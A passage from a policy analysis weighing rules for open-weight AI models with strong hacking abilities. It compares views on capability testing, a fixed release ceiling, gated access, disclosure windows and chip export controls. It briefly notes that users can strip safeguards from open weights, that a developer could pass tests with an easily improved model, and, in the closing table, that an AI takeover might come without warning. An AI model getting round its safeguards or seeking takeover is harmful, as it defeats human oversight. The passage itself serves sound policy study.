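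An article in Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The American framework of August, by contrast, exempted domestic open models from review.

Amodei does not say what should happen when an open model fails a test. The developer of a closed model could add filters and try again, but users can strip the safeguards from an open model. If companies could not publish the weights of models that failed, his policy would effectively ban the strongest open models. Alexander also saw this implication, writing that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and that readers could draw the obvious conclusion from Anthropic's position.

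A milder rule could let the company publish the model after a delay or after removing the dangerous ability. How much openness Amodei would allow therefore depends on the pass mark and the penalty for failing, neither of which he has specified.

Critics see a commercial motive. Lambert describes Anthropic's campaign against distillation as regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect a company from its competitors. Anthropic would benefit from limits on cheap Chinese models. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and signed the July letter, so a commercial interest doesn't determine a company's position. If a public body set the pass mark, that would address part of the suspicion while keeping the tests.

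### A fixed ceiling on open releases

A stricter policy would ban publishing the weights of any model above a set level of ability. Özcan and colleagues provide much of the reasoning for such a ban, although they propose several tiers of openness rather than a single limit. They would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can control the risks. They also warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe.

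With a ceiling, developers would know the rule before they spent money on training. The ceiling would also prevent a series of releases from adding up to a large risk when each one adds only a little, and it could apply before anyone was hurt.

The limit would have to depend on tests of hacking ability, since GLM-5.3 shows that size and computing power predict it poorly. Testers would need to retrain the model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Otherwise, a developer could pass the tests with a model that an attacker could quickly improve.

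A ceiling is useful only if it is above the best model already published. Since GLM-5.3 is already published, blocking a model that hacks less well and costs as much to run would protect hardly anyone. Each new release therefore raises the lowest useful ceiling. This counts against Alexander's advice to wait, because a government that acts after the first disaster will have fewer options.

But a permanent limit would also become too strict. A model that is dangerous while millions of computers lack a patch may be fairly harmless five years later, and a rule that still blocked it would deprive people of a useful tool. Regulators would have to raise the limit as defences improved.

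They would also need other countries to agree. Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world is not close to one. China's draft would require licences for leading models, but it would not work as a ceiling because open-source releases would be approved automatically.

### Measures short of a ban

Developers can reduce the risk without keeping the weights private forever by giving defenders gated access first and publishing the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Setting the publication date in advance would limit the developer's power to favour particular customers. But it would also limit how long defenders had to prepare, and a rival could publish an equally capable model before that date.

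Developers can also warn software makers about flaws before publishing a model that could find them. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they reveal a flaw. If organisations fixed half of their exposed systems in that time, they would fix about a tenth in Z.ai's two weeks. However, a developer can report only the flaws it has found, and people who run the model for longer, or with better tools, will find others.

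Removing hacking ability during training avoids the need for a deadline. But Lambert guesses that most of a model's hacking skill comes from being extremely good at coding. If he is right, a developer could leave out examples of malicious code fairly easily, but could not remove the ability to find flaws without making the model a worse programmer. Few companies would choose that while their rivals did not. Amodei thinks research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training may make open models safer. Independent testers would still need to check how cheaply someone could teach a model the missing skills.

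Export controls have little effect on weights that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still reduce the risks of these models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Amodei emphasises advanced chips, because American rules on chips can slow developers outside the reach of other American laws.

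Those rules have had large gaps. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule against it on 16 November. Lau and colleagues report that the department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Chip controls also slow a model's medical and defensive uses as much as its use for hacking. They address the threat Amodei fears, a hostile superpower, better than they address criminals with downloaded models.

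### The views compared

In the table, some of the entries in the last column are inferences, because not everyone has said what would change their mind.

| View | Is hacking serious in itself? | Is it a warning of something worse? | What release does it permit? | What evidence would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: wait for the first serious harm | Yes, but society can recover from it | It would alert governments to AI's dangers, but a takeover might come with no warning | Open weights for now; he expects a ban after serious attacks | A huge attack with no smaller ones before it, or billions in damage and no government response |
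| The July letter: no premature restrictions | Yes, but defenders need comparable models | The companies do not address this | Open weights, with protections against demonstrated harms | Harm from open models that clearly exceeds their value to defenders |
| Amodei: test all capable models | Yes, though less than authoritarian control of AI | Possibly; he wants tests for alignment problems alongside hacking | Open weights for models without dangerous capabilities; unclear for those that fail | Test results showing that a model's risks are small, or that its developer can reduce them |
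| Lambert: no general ban | Yes, and possibly a red line | He treats it as a specific problem | Open weights, perhaps with limits on narrow abilities | Open models keeping pace in hacking while defenders fail to fix important software |
| A fixed ceiling | Yes, because nobody can recall the weights | It can be, if the same models are gaining other dangerous abilities | Open weights below the ceiling, gated access above it | Defences that make the ability harmless, or proof that attackers can't restore skills a developer has removed |
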